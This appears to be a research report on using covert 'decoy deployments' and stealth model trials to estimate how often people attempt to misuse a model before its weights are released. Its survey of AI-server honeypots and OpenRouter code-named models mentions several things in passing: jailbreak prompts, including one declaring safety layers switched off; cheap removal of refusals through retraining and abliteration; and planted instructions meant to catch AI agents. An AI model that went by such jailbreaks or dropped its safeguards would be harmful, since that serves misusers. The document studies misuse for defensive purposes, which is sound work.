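# Using decoy deployments to measure real misuse rates before a model's open release

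## What a decoy deployment is and what it would measure

An AI developer can keep a model on its own computers and sell or give the public access to it through a chat page or an API (an interface that other programs call). Or it can publish the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. Publishing the weights is an open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts a release as open even when the developer keeps the training data to itself.

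A decoy deployment is a possible way to find out, before a model's open release, how often people will try to misuse it. The developer would temporarily run the model as a monitored service, hide from users what the service is for or who operates it, and count the attempts at harmful use. This count would serve as an estimate of attempted misuse after the weights are released, when nobody can count the attempts.

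The developer wants to know the misuse rate before an open release because it cannot undo the release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself, and restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI cannot do the same with its open model, gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop them using or sharing the copies.

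The safeguards do not travel well either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away again. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, one such retraining ran on a single graphics card, cost less than $200 and cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about one percent. Others edit the weights directly, and the result goes by the name of an abliterated model. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defences against this kind of tampering, puts the delay between a popular open release and its first public abliterated version at a matter of days. Some models hardly need the treatment. When Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, simple techniques got past its safeguards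 between 64% and 100% of the time. (They work at Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own models closed.)

Once a developer releases a model openly, it can no longer monitor usage, tighten filters or close accounts, as it could while hosting the model.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) names three main ways developers test for misuse before release: automated tests, red-teaming (experts deliberately trying to get harmful help out of the model) and uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. All three can show that a model would help a poisoner, but not how many people will ask for that help.

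### Honeypots and base rates

A decoy deployment resembles an older tool, the honeypot, which is a fake target that security researchers set up to attract intruders and record what they do. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gives the usual three levels of honeypot, sorted by how much the visitor can do. A low-interaction honeypot imitates only the basic structure of a service and gives canned replies. A medium-interaction honeypot has some working parts and can, for instance, keep track of what a visitor did a minute ago. A high-interaction honeypot offers the full system, which for an AI service would mean a real model answering real questions. A developer who wants to know what people ask over a whole conversation probably needs this level, since few people keep talking to a system that gives everyone the same reply.

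The word "honeypot" also has a newer use that is easy to confuse with this one. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, for example, describes a honeypot that plants hidden instructions on a server to find out whether an intruder is an AI program. In a decoy deployment, the developer offers the AI as bait and studies the people who use it.

A classic honeypot has no legitimate use, so, as Elzer and colleagues note, every contact with it is suspicious from the start. This does not hold for a decoy deployment, because people will also use a free and capable chatbot for homework, code and love letters. The operator has to pick out the misuse from a large volume of innocent traffic.

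The operator wants to measure the misuse base rate, which is the share of users, conversations or requests in a stated population that involve an attempt at harmful use. The rate depends on which of these units the operator counts. If 1,000 people send a decoy 10,000 requests, and ten of those people send 50 harmful requests each, then 1% of the people are misusers but 5% of the requests are misuse. The population matters at least as much, because the developer wants to know the rate among people who will run the downloaded weights, and the decoy measures it among people who found the decoy.

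Knowing the exact base rate of misuse would not be enough to decide whether to release a model. The expected harm depends on how many people use the model, what share of them try to misuse it, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. A decoy deployment directly measures the share who try to misuse the model, and may give some evidence of how often they succeed.

### Three designs

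The decoy can be a server that seems to have been left open by accident. Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own machine, requires no password by default. Elzer and colleagues cite a scan that found nearly 20,000 Ollama servers reachable from the public internet, so one more would not stand out. Visitors believe they have found a stranger's unguarded machine, and the lure is free computing with no account or terms of use. The Danish team built a decoy of this kind, called Ollure, with no model behind it, and most of what it recorded was automated scanning.

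A developer would have to put a real model there to collect conversations. But one of Ollama's normal commands copies a model's weights to an outside registry, so a fully faithful imitation running an unreleased model could leak its weights before the developer has decided whether to release them. The operator would have to fake that command, which would make the decoy slightly less realistic.

In another design, the developer offers the unreleased model to the public as a "stealth model", under a code name and without revealing who made it. Users know that the model is new, but in a decoy deployment they would not know that someone is counting misuse. The developer can observe the actual model it means to publish, in ordinary conversations with people who came to use a chatbot rather than to scan for open ports. But a stealth model still looks like a company's product, and a person with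 something to hide may well assume that the company keeps logs.

The remaining design involves no deception. The operator offers free access to a good model, tells users that it records what they write, and asks them to agree. WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, used this approach. Because this design is not a decoy, it makes a useful comparison. If a developer ran the same model with the same lure twice, once with the notice and once without, the difference between the two misuse rates would estimate how the notice affects behaviour. If the difference were small, there would be little reason to deceive anyone. But the comparison only works if nothing else differs, and an exposed server and a chatbot whose users have consented differ in nearly every other way, including who uses them, what those users expect and whether they are people or automated programs.

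### Which question a decoy answers

This evidence can be placed within *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), which divides the likelihood that people will use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose into three parts. Plausibility is whether the system can do the task even once, and red-teaming is the usual way to find out. Performance is how well, reliably and cheaply the system does it, and whether it beats what a bad actor already has, such as a search engine. Observed use is whether people use the system this way in practice. The framework does not cover severity, which the summary from CSET, Goldstein's research centre at Georgetown University, leaves to other work.

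Decoy deployments belong under observed use, which investigators normally study after a system is released. If the model has open weights, they then have to work from the outside, through criminal forums, leaked chat logs and interviews. Reading what users send is far more direct, but it is possible only while the developer still hosts the model. A decoy deployment would address the third question during that period.

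Within observed use, Goldstein and Sastry tell analysts to look at application, actor and frequency. In their example, analysts expect a terrorist group to ask a language model for a new chemical weapon. The analysts would have the wrong application in mind if the group instead used the model to plan the timing, location and communications of an ordinary attack, and the wrong actor if the requests came from a poorly resourced state. Frequency matters because one request from one person is a very different risk from dozens of groups asking every week. A decoy's logs should be good evidence of application and of frequency, which is what a base rate expresses. They are weak evidence of actors, because an internet address can identify a machine without revealing who used it, and a decoy that requires no account collects little else that could identify the user.

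One caution in the framework is that observers see only a selected part of the misuse, because people who misuse a system usually want to keep it secret. If the cases observers miss differ systematically from the cases they catch, the picture is biased, and collecting more data of the same kind can make the bias worse. A decoy's purpose is hidden to try to avoid this bias, since people who do not know they are being studied may behave as they otherwise would. It is doubtful how far this works, because users can still tell that the model runs on somebody else's computer, and the most careful misusers are the most likely to wait for a version they can run on their own.

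Goldstein and Sastry also point out that to learn how a propaganda agency would use a new model, researchers would have to give the agency the model, which would be unethical. A decoy has a milder form of the same problem. If it answers harmful requests, it helps the people who make them. If it refuses, those people may rephrase or leave, and researchers can't learn from the log what they would have done with a model that complies.

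### Why observe at all

The best argument for watching real users is that experts often guess wrong about them. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American government analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

OpenAI had a similar experience with its first commercial language models, which it offered through an API from June 2020, at first to a small group. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) explains that the company had built its rules and detection systems around the dangers its own research had predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. OpenAI then stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including writing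 spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The company had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common.

OpenAI had also based a safeguard on the wrong forecast. Past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand, so the company capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI began to suspect that short posts, which boost misleading content already in circulation, might be the greater risk. A red team would not have found this mistake by testing what the model could write, because the mistake was about what people wanted from it.

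This is good but partial evidence for decoys. The episode shows that real use can overturn a forecast. But OpenAI gave a count of actors without a total to divide it by, so its account contains no base rate, and it could list only the misuse it had caught. Its users also knew whose service they were using, and for most of the period they had to get access through a waitlist. OpenAI's account provides no evidence on whether the share of misuse measured on one service predicts the share on another.

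### No published trial

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published results from a decoy deployment used to estimate misuse before an open release. The closest equivalents are open trials and staged releases.

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 and released larger and larger versions over several months. The full model followed in November, after the feared harms had not appeared, though The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that this was partly because alternatives already existed. Stability AI ran a beta test of its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights in August 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that the test included deliberate probing for sexual images of real people made without their consent, and models derived from Stable Diffusion later became effective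 tools for making them. A trial period can produce a misuse rate only if someone decides beforehand which misuse to look for.

Recent releases leave a short window between hosted access and the release of weights, in which a decoy could run. Moonshot AI began serving its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Vetted security partners tried that model before access widened. Both companies ran these previews under their own names. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, describe the GLM-5.3 sequence but give no count of misuse from it. The analyses they recommend before release are tampering tests and comparisons with existing tools. They suggest that, after release, developers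 treat abuse of similar hosted models as a clue to what people do with downloaded ones. A decoy deployment would rely on the same inference before release.

A footnote in Casper and colleagues comes closest to proposing the method. They recommend opening a model in stages so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses, and one possible stage is a service that lets customers retrain the model on their own data without receiving the weights. They write that a developer at that stage will typically not want to restrict what customers train on, because it wants to see realistic misuse, and that malicious customers will then have little reason to disguise their data. That last inference seems too quick, because fear of being identified is also a reason to disguise data, and lifting the restrictions does not remove it. The same paper sets aside ordinary beta testing on the ground that it poses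 no open technical problems specific to open models. That is reasonable if the developer only wants to learn about unexpected uses. But a developer that wants a misuse rate it can apply to the people who download the weights has to work out how they differ from the test users, which is a hard open problem.

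## What decoy AI servers on the internet have recorded

Security researchers already run decoys that look like AI servers left open by accident, to learn how intruders find such servers and what they do to them. Most of these decoys don't run a model. None of the researchers set out to estimate a misuse base rate, but they have published counts of what strangers send to an unsecured AI server, and a developer considering this design would have to start from those counts.

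### How Ollure imitates a model server

Ollure, the decoy that Elzer and colleagues built at the Technical University of Denmark, is a small web program that imitates Ollama's API. A visitor connects through Ollama's usual port, without a password, and can ask which version of Ollama is running and which models it has. Ollure returns a list of well-known open models, such as llama3.1:70b. The visitor can then send a prompt, download another model or delete one, and gets a reply or an error message in the format a real Ollama server uses.

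Ollure runs no model, so without added delays it would reply suspiciously fast. The team called each function of a real Ollama server ten times, timed the replies and built similar delays into the decoy. A reply to a prompt takes two to three seconds. If the visitor names a model that is not supposed to be in memory, Ollure adds 52 to 54 seconds, about the time a real server needs to swap one model for another. A simulated download of an eight-billion-parameter model takes eight and a half minutes.

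The team wrote a simple version and a fuller one. The simple version gives every visitor the same list of models and the same reply to every prompt. The fuller version tracks sessions by treating requests from the same internet address and client software as one visitor until half an hour passes without a request. If a visitor deletes a model, it disappears from that visitor's next list. The fuller version also has a dictionary of replies to common prompts. For other prompts, it can repeat a phrase or calculate a simple sum on request, but it cannot write an essay or explain code.

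### What Ollure recorded

The team ran each version in two places, a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and the university's own network, for 84 days from 29 June to 20 September 2026. The four instances logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. In 79% of the interactions, the visitor only wanted information about the server or its models. A typical address sent an instance two or three requests, while the busiest sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total.

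Visitors sent 56,063 inference requests, meaning requests to run a model on some input. More than half were arithmetic questions, such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?" In most of the others, visitors greeted the model, told it to repeat a number or had it spell a string of letters backwards. Nobody needs a language model for these tasks, so the senders were almost certainly programs checking whether a working model was there.

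Elzer and colleagues classed 19 prompts as toxic, but these had only nine different wordings. One asked for a recipe for making methamphetamine at home. The team describes these prompts as tests of the model's guardrails, so some of the 19 may have come from a program checking whether the model refuses, rather than from someone who wanted the answer.

Of 3,832 requests to download models, 501 named an abliterated model. The paper treats this as preparation for misuse, which is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin. All the download requests came from 45 addresses, and the 501 named only eight different models, so a handful of automated programs could have sent them. People also have legal uses for models that never refuse, such as writing sexual fiction. Visitors mostly used the abliterated models on Ollure's list for innocuous purposes. They sent 165 prompts to these models through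 Ollama's single-prompt function, and at most four were toxic, because that function received only four toxic prompts in all.

### Scanners and free computing

A larger network recorded similar traffic a few months later. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the company Vectoral set up to collect data for the fraud-detection product it sells. They imitated Ollama and two other programs for serving models, LiteLLM and vLLM, and appeared to have been left open for free use by mistake. In four weeks from late October 2026, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests only asked for model lists or version numbers or checked whether the server was running. Many of the rest were attempts to find passwords or to exploit software that the decoys did not run.

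Only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate text. Lenhard counts 32 or 33 addresses that sent jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model break its rules. The count includes visitors who tried to make the model reveal its hidden instructions, which is hardly a dangerous use. Lenhard found only one address clearly used to seek help with cyberattacks. It sent a prompt declaring that the model was an "offensive security engine" with every safety layer switched off.

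Smaller or earlier decoys add little evidence about what people want from a model. HIVE-AI, which imitates five AI services, received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. Elzer and colleagues note that its creators ran it at a single site, mainly to test a system for analysing the logs. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of these sessions (88%) in eleven days, sending harmless test prompts, most often "hi" and a question about the number of states in the United States.

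GreyNoise thinks the two addresses belonged to a professional attacker looking for misconfigured servers that expose access to paid models. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same question in other decoys' logs and thinks the senders want to find open models to use, not necessarily to break into them. Under both explanations, the visitor wants computing that someone else pays for, but a developer can't learn from either what the visitor would do with it.

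Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a researcher made a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, look like a powerful AI server. The server appeared to run a version of the Qwen3 coding model with its safety training removed, but it replied with 500 answers that the researcher had saved from a real Qwen3 model. It handled more than 113,000 requests in a month. One visitor wanted it to work through the technical documentation for a microprocessor, another wanted an erotic novel, and a third wanted social media posts about new software vulnerabilities sorted into a structured form. These are only examples, without counts of how common each kind of request was. Most of them look like ordinary work that somebody did not want to pay for, although a model with no restrictions should have attracted people with harmful plans.

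"Misuse" therefore means something different to the people who run these decoys than to a developer planning an open release. Decoy operators protect servers, so they count any unauthorized use as misuse. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, for instance, sorts its findings by how intruders attacked the servers. The developer would count the microprocessor job as harmless, and would have little interest in the 27 requests in which visitors to Ollure tried to plant a message begging the owner for bitcoin. People who download a model run it on a machine they choose, so they have no need to break into someone else's server.

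These decoys also attract the wrong visitors for the developer's purpose. Most people who would download a new model to write, code or experiment do not search the internet for unlocked servers, so the decoys rarely record them. The software a decoy imitates narrows its audience further. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy at the University of Luxembourg whose visitors mostly named models small enough for a home graphics card. Hammouchi and Lenzini suspect this is partly because programs that look for Ollama servers already expect small models. In eight weeks the decoy recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of those addresses sent only one request. They draw no conclusion about a wider population, and the same caution seems right for all the decoys in this group.

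Ordinary users sometimes reach an open server through a middleman, although the server's operator may see only the middleman's address. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case from August 2026 in which someone found a decoy and offered it to others as part of a "free" AI service. The decoy then received a genuine session from a coding assistant, including file listings and earlier conversation. The programmer may not have known where the requests were going.

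### How the unit of count changes the rate

The published figures yield several different misuse rates for the same decoy, some directly from the totals and others after a little arithmetic.

| Decoy | Suspect activity | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollure | 19 toxic prompts | 290,887 interactions of all kinds | 0.0065% |
| Ollure | 19 toxic prompts | 56,063 inference requests | 0.034% |
| Ollure | 15 toxic chat requests | 2,841 chat requests | 0.53% |
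| Ollure | 8 distinct toxic chats | 131 distinct chats | 6.1% |
| Vectoral | 32 addresses that tried jailbreaks or prompt extraction | 11,312 addresses | 0.28% |
| Vectoral | Requests of this kind | 426,832 requests | 1.8% |
| Vectoral | The same 32 addresses | About 680 addresses that asked for text | About 5% |
| Vectoral | Requests of this kind | All requests for generated text | About 24% |

The highest Ollure figure is more than 900 times the lowest, mostly because the figures use different denominators. Scanners that only read the list of models have no chance to ask for anything harmful, so dividing by all interactions makes misuse look rarer when there are more scanners. Dividing by inference requests excludes those scanners but still includes tens of thousands of arithmetic questions. Counting each wording once removes most of the repetition. For example, 1,741 of the chat requests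 were greetings, with only 15 different wordings. Counted this way, eight toxic wordings make up 6% of the total.

On Vectoral's decoys, misuse is about six times as common when measured by requests as by addresses, because the 32 addresses behind it sent about 240 requests each, or some 7,700 in total, while the average visitor sent 38. A single busy program can also shift the result. One client sent 6,408 requests to multiply 17 by 19, nearly as many as all the jailbreak and prompt extraction requests combined.

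For an open release, the most useful figure would be the share of people who attempt misuse, because the developer wants to multiply it by the number of people who will use the model. None of the decoys can measure this. The share of addresses that attempt misuse comes closest, but a person can use many addresses or share one with many others. Even this share is uncertain for Ollure, because Elzer and colleagues do not state how many addresses sent the 19 toxic prompts. The number must be between one and 19, so the share is between 0.04% and 0.7%.

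An older project shows how fragile such counts become when what is being counted is very rare. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a honeypot that Palisade Research runs to catch AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next. A visitor that obeys one of the honeypot's hidden instructions counts as a potential agent, and one that also responds within about 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read and type, counts as a confirmed agent. In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts to break in and eight potential agents.

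By December 2025, Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The dashboard's list of sources shows that the 14 potential agents were 14 attempts from seven addresses, so there may have been only seven separate agents or fewer.

This result is early, and there is good reason to think the method undercounts agents. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. An agent that ignores these instructions looks like any other program. If the detector catches a smaller share of agents every year, its count could stay flat while the true number grows, and no one could tell from the dashboard alone.

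### Why intent rarely shows without a model

Visitors to an open AI server tend to check first that it is running, then which model it runs, and only then what the model can do. Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, observed this pattern from February to June 2026. It counted roughly 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, to check that the server was running, but only 446, from 57 addresses, for the model to identify itself. Anyone who wanted help with something harmful would probably ask after all three steps.

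A decoy without a model usually fails at the last stage. The most common test in Vectoral's logs was a riddle about a farmer whose sheep run away, and the senders changed the numbers every time so that a stored answer would be wrong. Visitors to Ollure told it to remember a word and later asked for the word back. In the third week of the experiment that Kaspersky retells, one widely used scanning program began sending simple abstract questions that a real model could answer but saved replies could not.

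A visitor has no reason to stay if the decoy fails their test. The log then contains only the test question, such as a riddle about sheep, and the operator cannot tell whether the visitor wanted instructions for making poison, help with a love letter, or working servers to list for sale. Such a decoy could therefore record few harmful prompts whether few or most of its visitors had harmful intent.

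Hammouchi and Lenzini defend leaving out the model on the grounds that stored replies cost little and give intruders no live model to hijack. They accept that a visitor can expose the decoy by testing whether it reasons, but expect only a small minority of the traffic to do so. This is plausible for the traffic as a whole, since most visitors never send a prompt. It is much less plausible for the visitors who do, because more than half of Ollure's inference requests were sums with an answer that the sender could check. Ollure can calculate, so it passes that test, but InferD picks its reply from a stock of 40 to 60 and would usually fail. Only people who send prompts could go on to misuse a model, so a decoy like InferD probably loses many of the visitors a developer most wants to observe.

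AI agents are an important exception. Model servers of this type keep no memory between requests, so an agent's software has to send its instructions, its list of tools and the conversation so far with every request. In March 2026, Zenity Labs' decoys received a 140,000-character prompt containing the full instructions for Strix, an automated program for finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The target was the website of a French auction house. The day before, another visitor had sent the definitions of 150 hacking tools, but no target. In these cases the operator could tell the purpose from a single request, even though no model ever answered.

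Still, an attack tool's purpose does not establish its user's intent. Security professionals run programs like Strix against their own clients' systems, and the prompt included a claim that the user had full authorisation. Zenity Labs judges that the activity departs from standard research practice and crosses ethical boundaries. That seems right, since a professional is unlikely to route a client's data through a stranger's server, but it is an inference from the visitor's behaviour. This kind of inference also helps only with agents, because a person who wants dangerous advice from a chatbot is likely to start with an ordinary message such as "hi".

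The best example of what a decoy can record when it runs a working model is from 2024. In June of that year, researchers at the security company Permiso put an access key for Amazon's Bedrock, a service that runs models such as Claude, in a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, as if someone had left it there by mistake. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that people tried to use the key within minutes. The decoy was connected to real models and logged every prompt and answer. Traffic stayed low for about six weeks. Then one user's activity jumped, and in two days the models answered more than 75,000 prompts, almost all of them sexual role-play. The prompts used well-known jailbreaks, and a small share involved the sexual exploitation of children. Amazon blocked the access about 35 hours after the surge began.

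Stored replies could not have captured this, because a role-play continues only if the model responds in character. The case is also an extreme example of how results depend on whether one counts requests, addresses or people. Almost all the requests in the log were jailbroken sexual content, but nearly all of the prompts came from one address in Moldova. Permiso concluded that somebody there was running a chatbot service and passing on its customers' messages, and nobody outside the service knows how many people wrote them.

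If Permiso had closed the decoy after a month, it would have missed nearly all of this traffic. A developer may have even less time than that, as Moonshot's window with Kimi K3 was only eleven days.

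## Unreleased models offered under hidden names

A decoy with no model behind it loses many visitors as soon as they test it. Stealth models, which several AI companies already offer under hidden names, avoid this problem because a real model answers users. The companies offer them to get feedback and publicity, and there is no sign that any of them ran a trial to count misuse. But a developer could turn a stealth model trial into a decoy deployment without changing much that users see.

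Many of these stealth models appear on OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to many companies' models through a single API. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), reports that OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA have all used it this way, and that Chinese companies increasingly release new models first on foreign developer platforms. According to GeekPark, programmers abroad have often heard of a Chinese company without trying its models, and a free model with a mysterious name attracts more of them than the company's own name would.

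### From listing to release

A trial starts when OpenRouter lists the model under a code name and offers it for free. Users accept OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), which gives them access in exchange for what they write. The agreement also allows the developer to stay anonymous and bans users from writing malware, developing weapons and getting around the model's guardrails.

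OpenRouter passes each prompt to the developer's servers and sends the answer back. According to its guide to data handling, OpenRouter stores neither by default, so the developer holds the main record. The contract provides for a hashed identifier with each user's text, which is a code that distinguishes users without naming them. The developer must not try to identify them.

Outsiders can identify a hidden model's developer by how the model splits text into tokens, the small pieces it reads, because companies tend to split text the same way from one model to the next. They can send test prompts and compare the token counts the API reports with those of known models, as the blogger davedean explained in *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) two days after that model appeared. The counts can suggest the model's family but not the exact model. Error messages can also reveal the developer, and Roo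 Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* recommends replacing them with generic ones.

A model's own answers can also reveal who made it. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* reports that Pony Alpha identified itself as a GLM model in response to certain prompts. But Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* reports that when a reporter asked Hunter Alpha who had made it, it replied that it knew only its name, its size and how much text it could take in.

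These leaks are less serious for a decoy deployment than they look. A user who recognises the developer learns who holds their prompts, but can't tell from a token count that the developer is measuring misuse.

### Four trials

OpenRouter's listings for *Cypher Alpha* (2025), *Pony Alpha* (2026), *Hunter Alpha* (2026) and *Ox Alpha* (2026) include the dates and the notices to users. Most of the other details come from the developers' later announcements.

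| Code name | Listed | Developer | Notice to users | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cypher Alpha | 1 July 2025 | Not named | Developer logs everything and may use it for this model and other products | Unknown |
| Pony Alpha | 6 February 2026 | Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Developer logs everything and may use it to improve the model | Yes, as GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026 | Xiaomi | Same as Pony Alpha | None known for this model; yes for a successor |
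| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | Z.ai | Developer keeps everything but does not train on it | Yes, as GLM-5.3-Flash |

Pony Alpha handled more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to Hugging Face, and Zhipu acknowledged the model as its own after five days. The company's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), says that hiding the brand made the feedback "pure and unbiased". It also breaks down users' guesses about the model's identity, though not their misuse of it: 25% guessed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 20% DeepSeek and 10% Grok, and the rest guessed correctly. Zhipu then published GLM-5 openly. OpenRouter describes Pony Alpha as an early testing version of GLM-5, so the weights that people downloaded may have differed somewhat from the model they had tried.

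The gap between the tested model and the released one was wider for Hunter Alpha. Reuters reported that the model had processed more than 160 billion tokens by its first Sunday on the platform, while many users took it for a new DeepSeek model. A week after the listing appeared, Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro and put total use at over a trillion tokens. Xiaomi had kept changing the model during that week. It then sold MiMo-V2-Pro through an API. The weights it later published belonged to the next series, MiMo-V2.5, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*. If Xiaomi had measured misuse of Hunter Alpha, the figure would have described a model two versions away from the one people could download.

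In *New Stealth Model* (2025), OpenRouter presented Cypher Alpha as the work of "Cypher Labs, a fictional provider", so users were told from the start that the maker was invented. The listing still names no real developer, so outsiders cannot check whether the weights were ever released or connect a release to any misuse the developer may have counted.

Ox Alpha comes closest to a decoy deployment before an open release. OpenCode, a coding assistant that also carried the model, offered it free for a week with almost no usage limit. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* gives the developer's stated capacity as 100 trillion tokens a day. On 26 August, six days after the listing, Z.ai revealed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face, the main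 public site for sharing models, by the next day. The developer had a working model, a hidden name, stored conversations and an open release immediately afterwards, but it published no count of misuse.

While Ox Alpha was running, Z.ai was still withholding the weights of a different, larger model, GLM-5.3, because it worried about that model's skill at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai has apparently never suggested that the Ox Alpha logs influenced the release of either model. Ox Alpha's weights came out almost as soon as the trial ended, so any useful analysis of the logs would have had to run while conversations were still coming in.

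### What the notices promise

All four developers told users that they kept records. For Pony Alpha and Hunter Alpha, OpenRouter warned that prompts and completions (the model's answers) "are logged by the provider and may be used to improve the model". The Cypher Alpha notice extended this use to "other products and services". It also made users responsible for keeping out personal data, and for giving their own customers any required notices and getting any required consents. Under the Ox Alpha notice, prompts and completions "are retained by the provider and are not used for training".

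None of the notices mentions counting misuse. A decoy deployment on OpenRouter could use the same wording and hide only its purpose, though such a notice may not amount to consent.

Some later trials come with a promise of less storage. The notice for Crouton Alpha, which OpenRouter's *Stealth* page lists from 3 November 2026, says only that the provider "may" retain prompts. For Union Alpha, which appeared in September, OpenCode told users that the provider kept no data, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*. A developer who promises to keep no data could still run a classifier on each request as it arrives and store only the totals. But nobody could later check the classifier's decisions or look for a kind of misuse the developer had not thought of.

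Under the version of the contract dated 14 September 2026, after all four trials, users license their text to the developer only to "train, evaluate, and improve" the stealth model. Measuring misuse before a release is arguably evaluation. However, the licence applies only if the listing discloses that the developer will train on the text, so a developer who promises not to train, as Z.ai did, would have a less certain right to study the conversations.

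Users also have to take these promises on trust. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake passwords to AI services to see whether anyone would use them. According to Dragos, at least three companies that run models had been breached. In November OpenRouter removed three providers, which it did not name, and withdrew 125 model connections from its list of those that store nothing. Nothing links the incident to a stealth model, but it gives careful misusers good reason to doubt any promise that prompts aren't kept. Intruders may also want to steal a developer's log of harmful requests.

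### What the companies have published

The companies have published a lot about the models' popularity. Xiaomi, for example, reported which applications sent Hunter Alpha the most traffic. Z.ai also reported that Ox Alpha ran entirely on Chinese chips. No misuse rate appears to be public for any of the four trials or any other stealth trial, and none can be calculated from the public figures.

One reason is that OpenRouter's public statistics count tokens. Ox Alpha processed about 23.2 trillion tokens in seven days, roughly twice as many as the next model, but Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) notes that this doesn't show how many users or requests there were. The software vendor MindStudio puts the number of users at more than 500,000, but it also says the six-day anonymous trial lasted for months, so its figure deserves little trust.

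Tokens are a particularly bad unit for measuring misuse. Suppose ten people use a stealth model. Nine of them run coding sessions of two million tokens each, and the tenth asks for a poison recipe in an exchange of 2,000 tokens. One user in ten has attempted misuse, but the attempt makes up about 0.01% of the tokens. Outsiders can't avoid this problem, but the developer can, because its logs contain the requests and the identifiers.

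### What a working model lets the developer see

With a real model, the developer can follow a whole task. Someone might ask for a copy of a bank's login page, then for code to save whatever visitors type into it, then for a message telling customers to log in again. A web designer could have an innocent reason for the first request, but the three together look like a plan to steal passwords. The developer can also see whether the code worked.

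The hashed identifiers should make it possible to recognise repeat users. Someone who asks one shocking question on the first evening and never returns is probably testing the new model, unlike someone who comes back on four days to improve the same piece of malware. A count of requests would not distinguish them. This works only if a user's identifier stays the same throughout the trial, which the contract does not specify.

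The developer can also watch what people do after a refusal. They may give up, rephrase the request, claim to be security researchers or break the task into harmless-looking parts. Persisting shows some determination, but people who give up still matter for an open release, because a copy with its refusals removed would have answered them. The developer could serve two versions of the model that refuse at different rates to estimate how much refusals change what people ask for. A decoy with stored replies can't do this because it has no capable answer to withhold.

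### Limits of a stealth trial

The users are mostly programmers and their software. Reuters found that much of Hunter Alpha's traffic came from development tools and agent programs such as OpenClaw, and Xiaomi reported that the applications with the most calls were all coding tools. This is a good population for studying malware requests but a poor one for studying misuse such as fake intimate images or propaganda, and correcting for that skew is a separate problem.

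A hidden name also attracts people who want to identify the model, and their test prompts add to the total traffic. According to SiliconANGLE, one tester compared Ox Alpha with other models on nine technical fingerprints and found that it matched GLM-5.3 on six. Other people presumably test a new model's guardrails out of curiosity, which would add harmful-looking requests from users who plan no harm. These extra prompts could therefore raise or lower the measured misuse rate.

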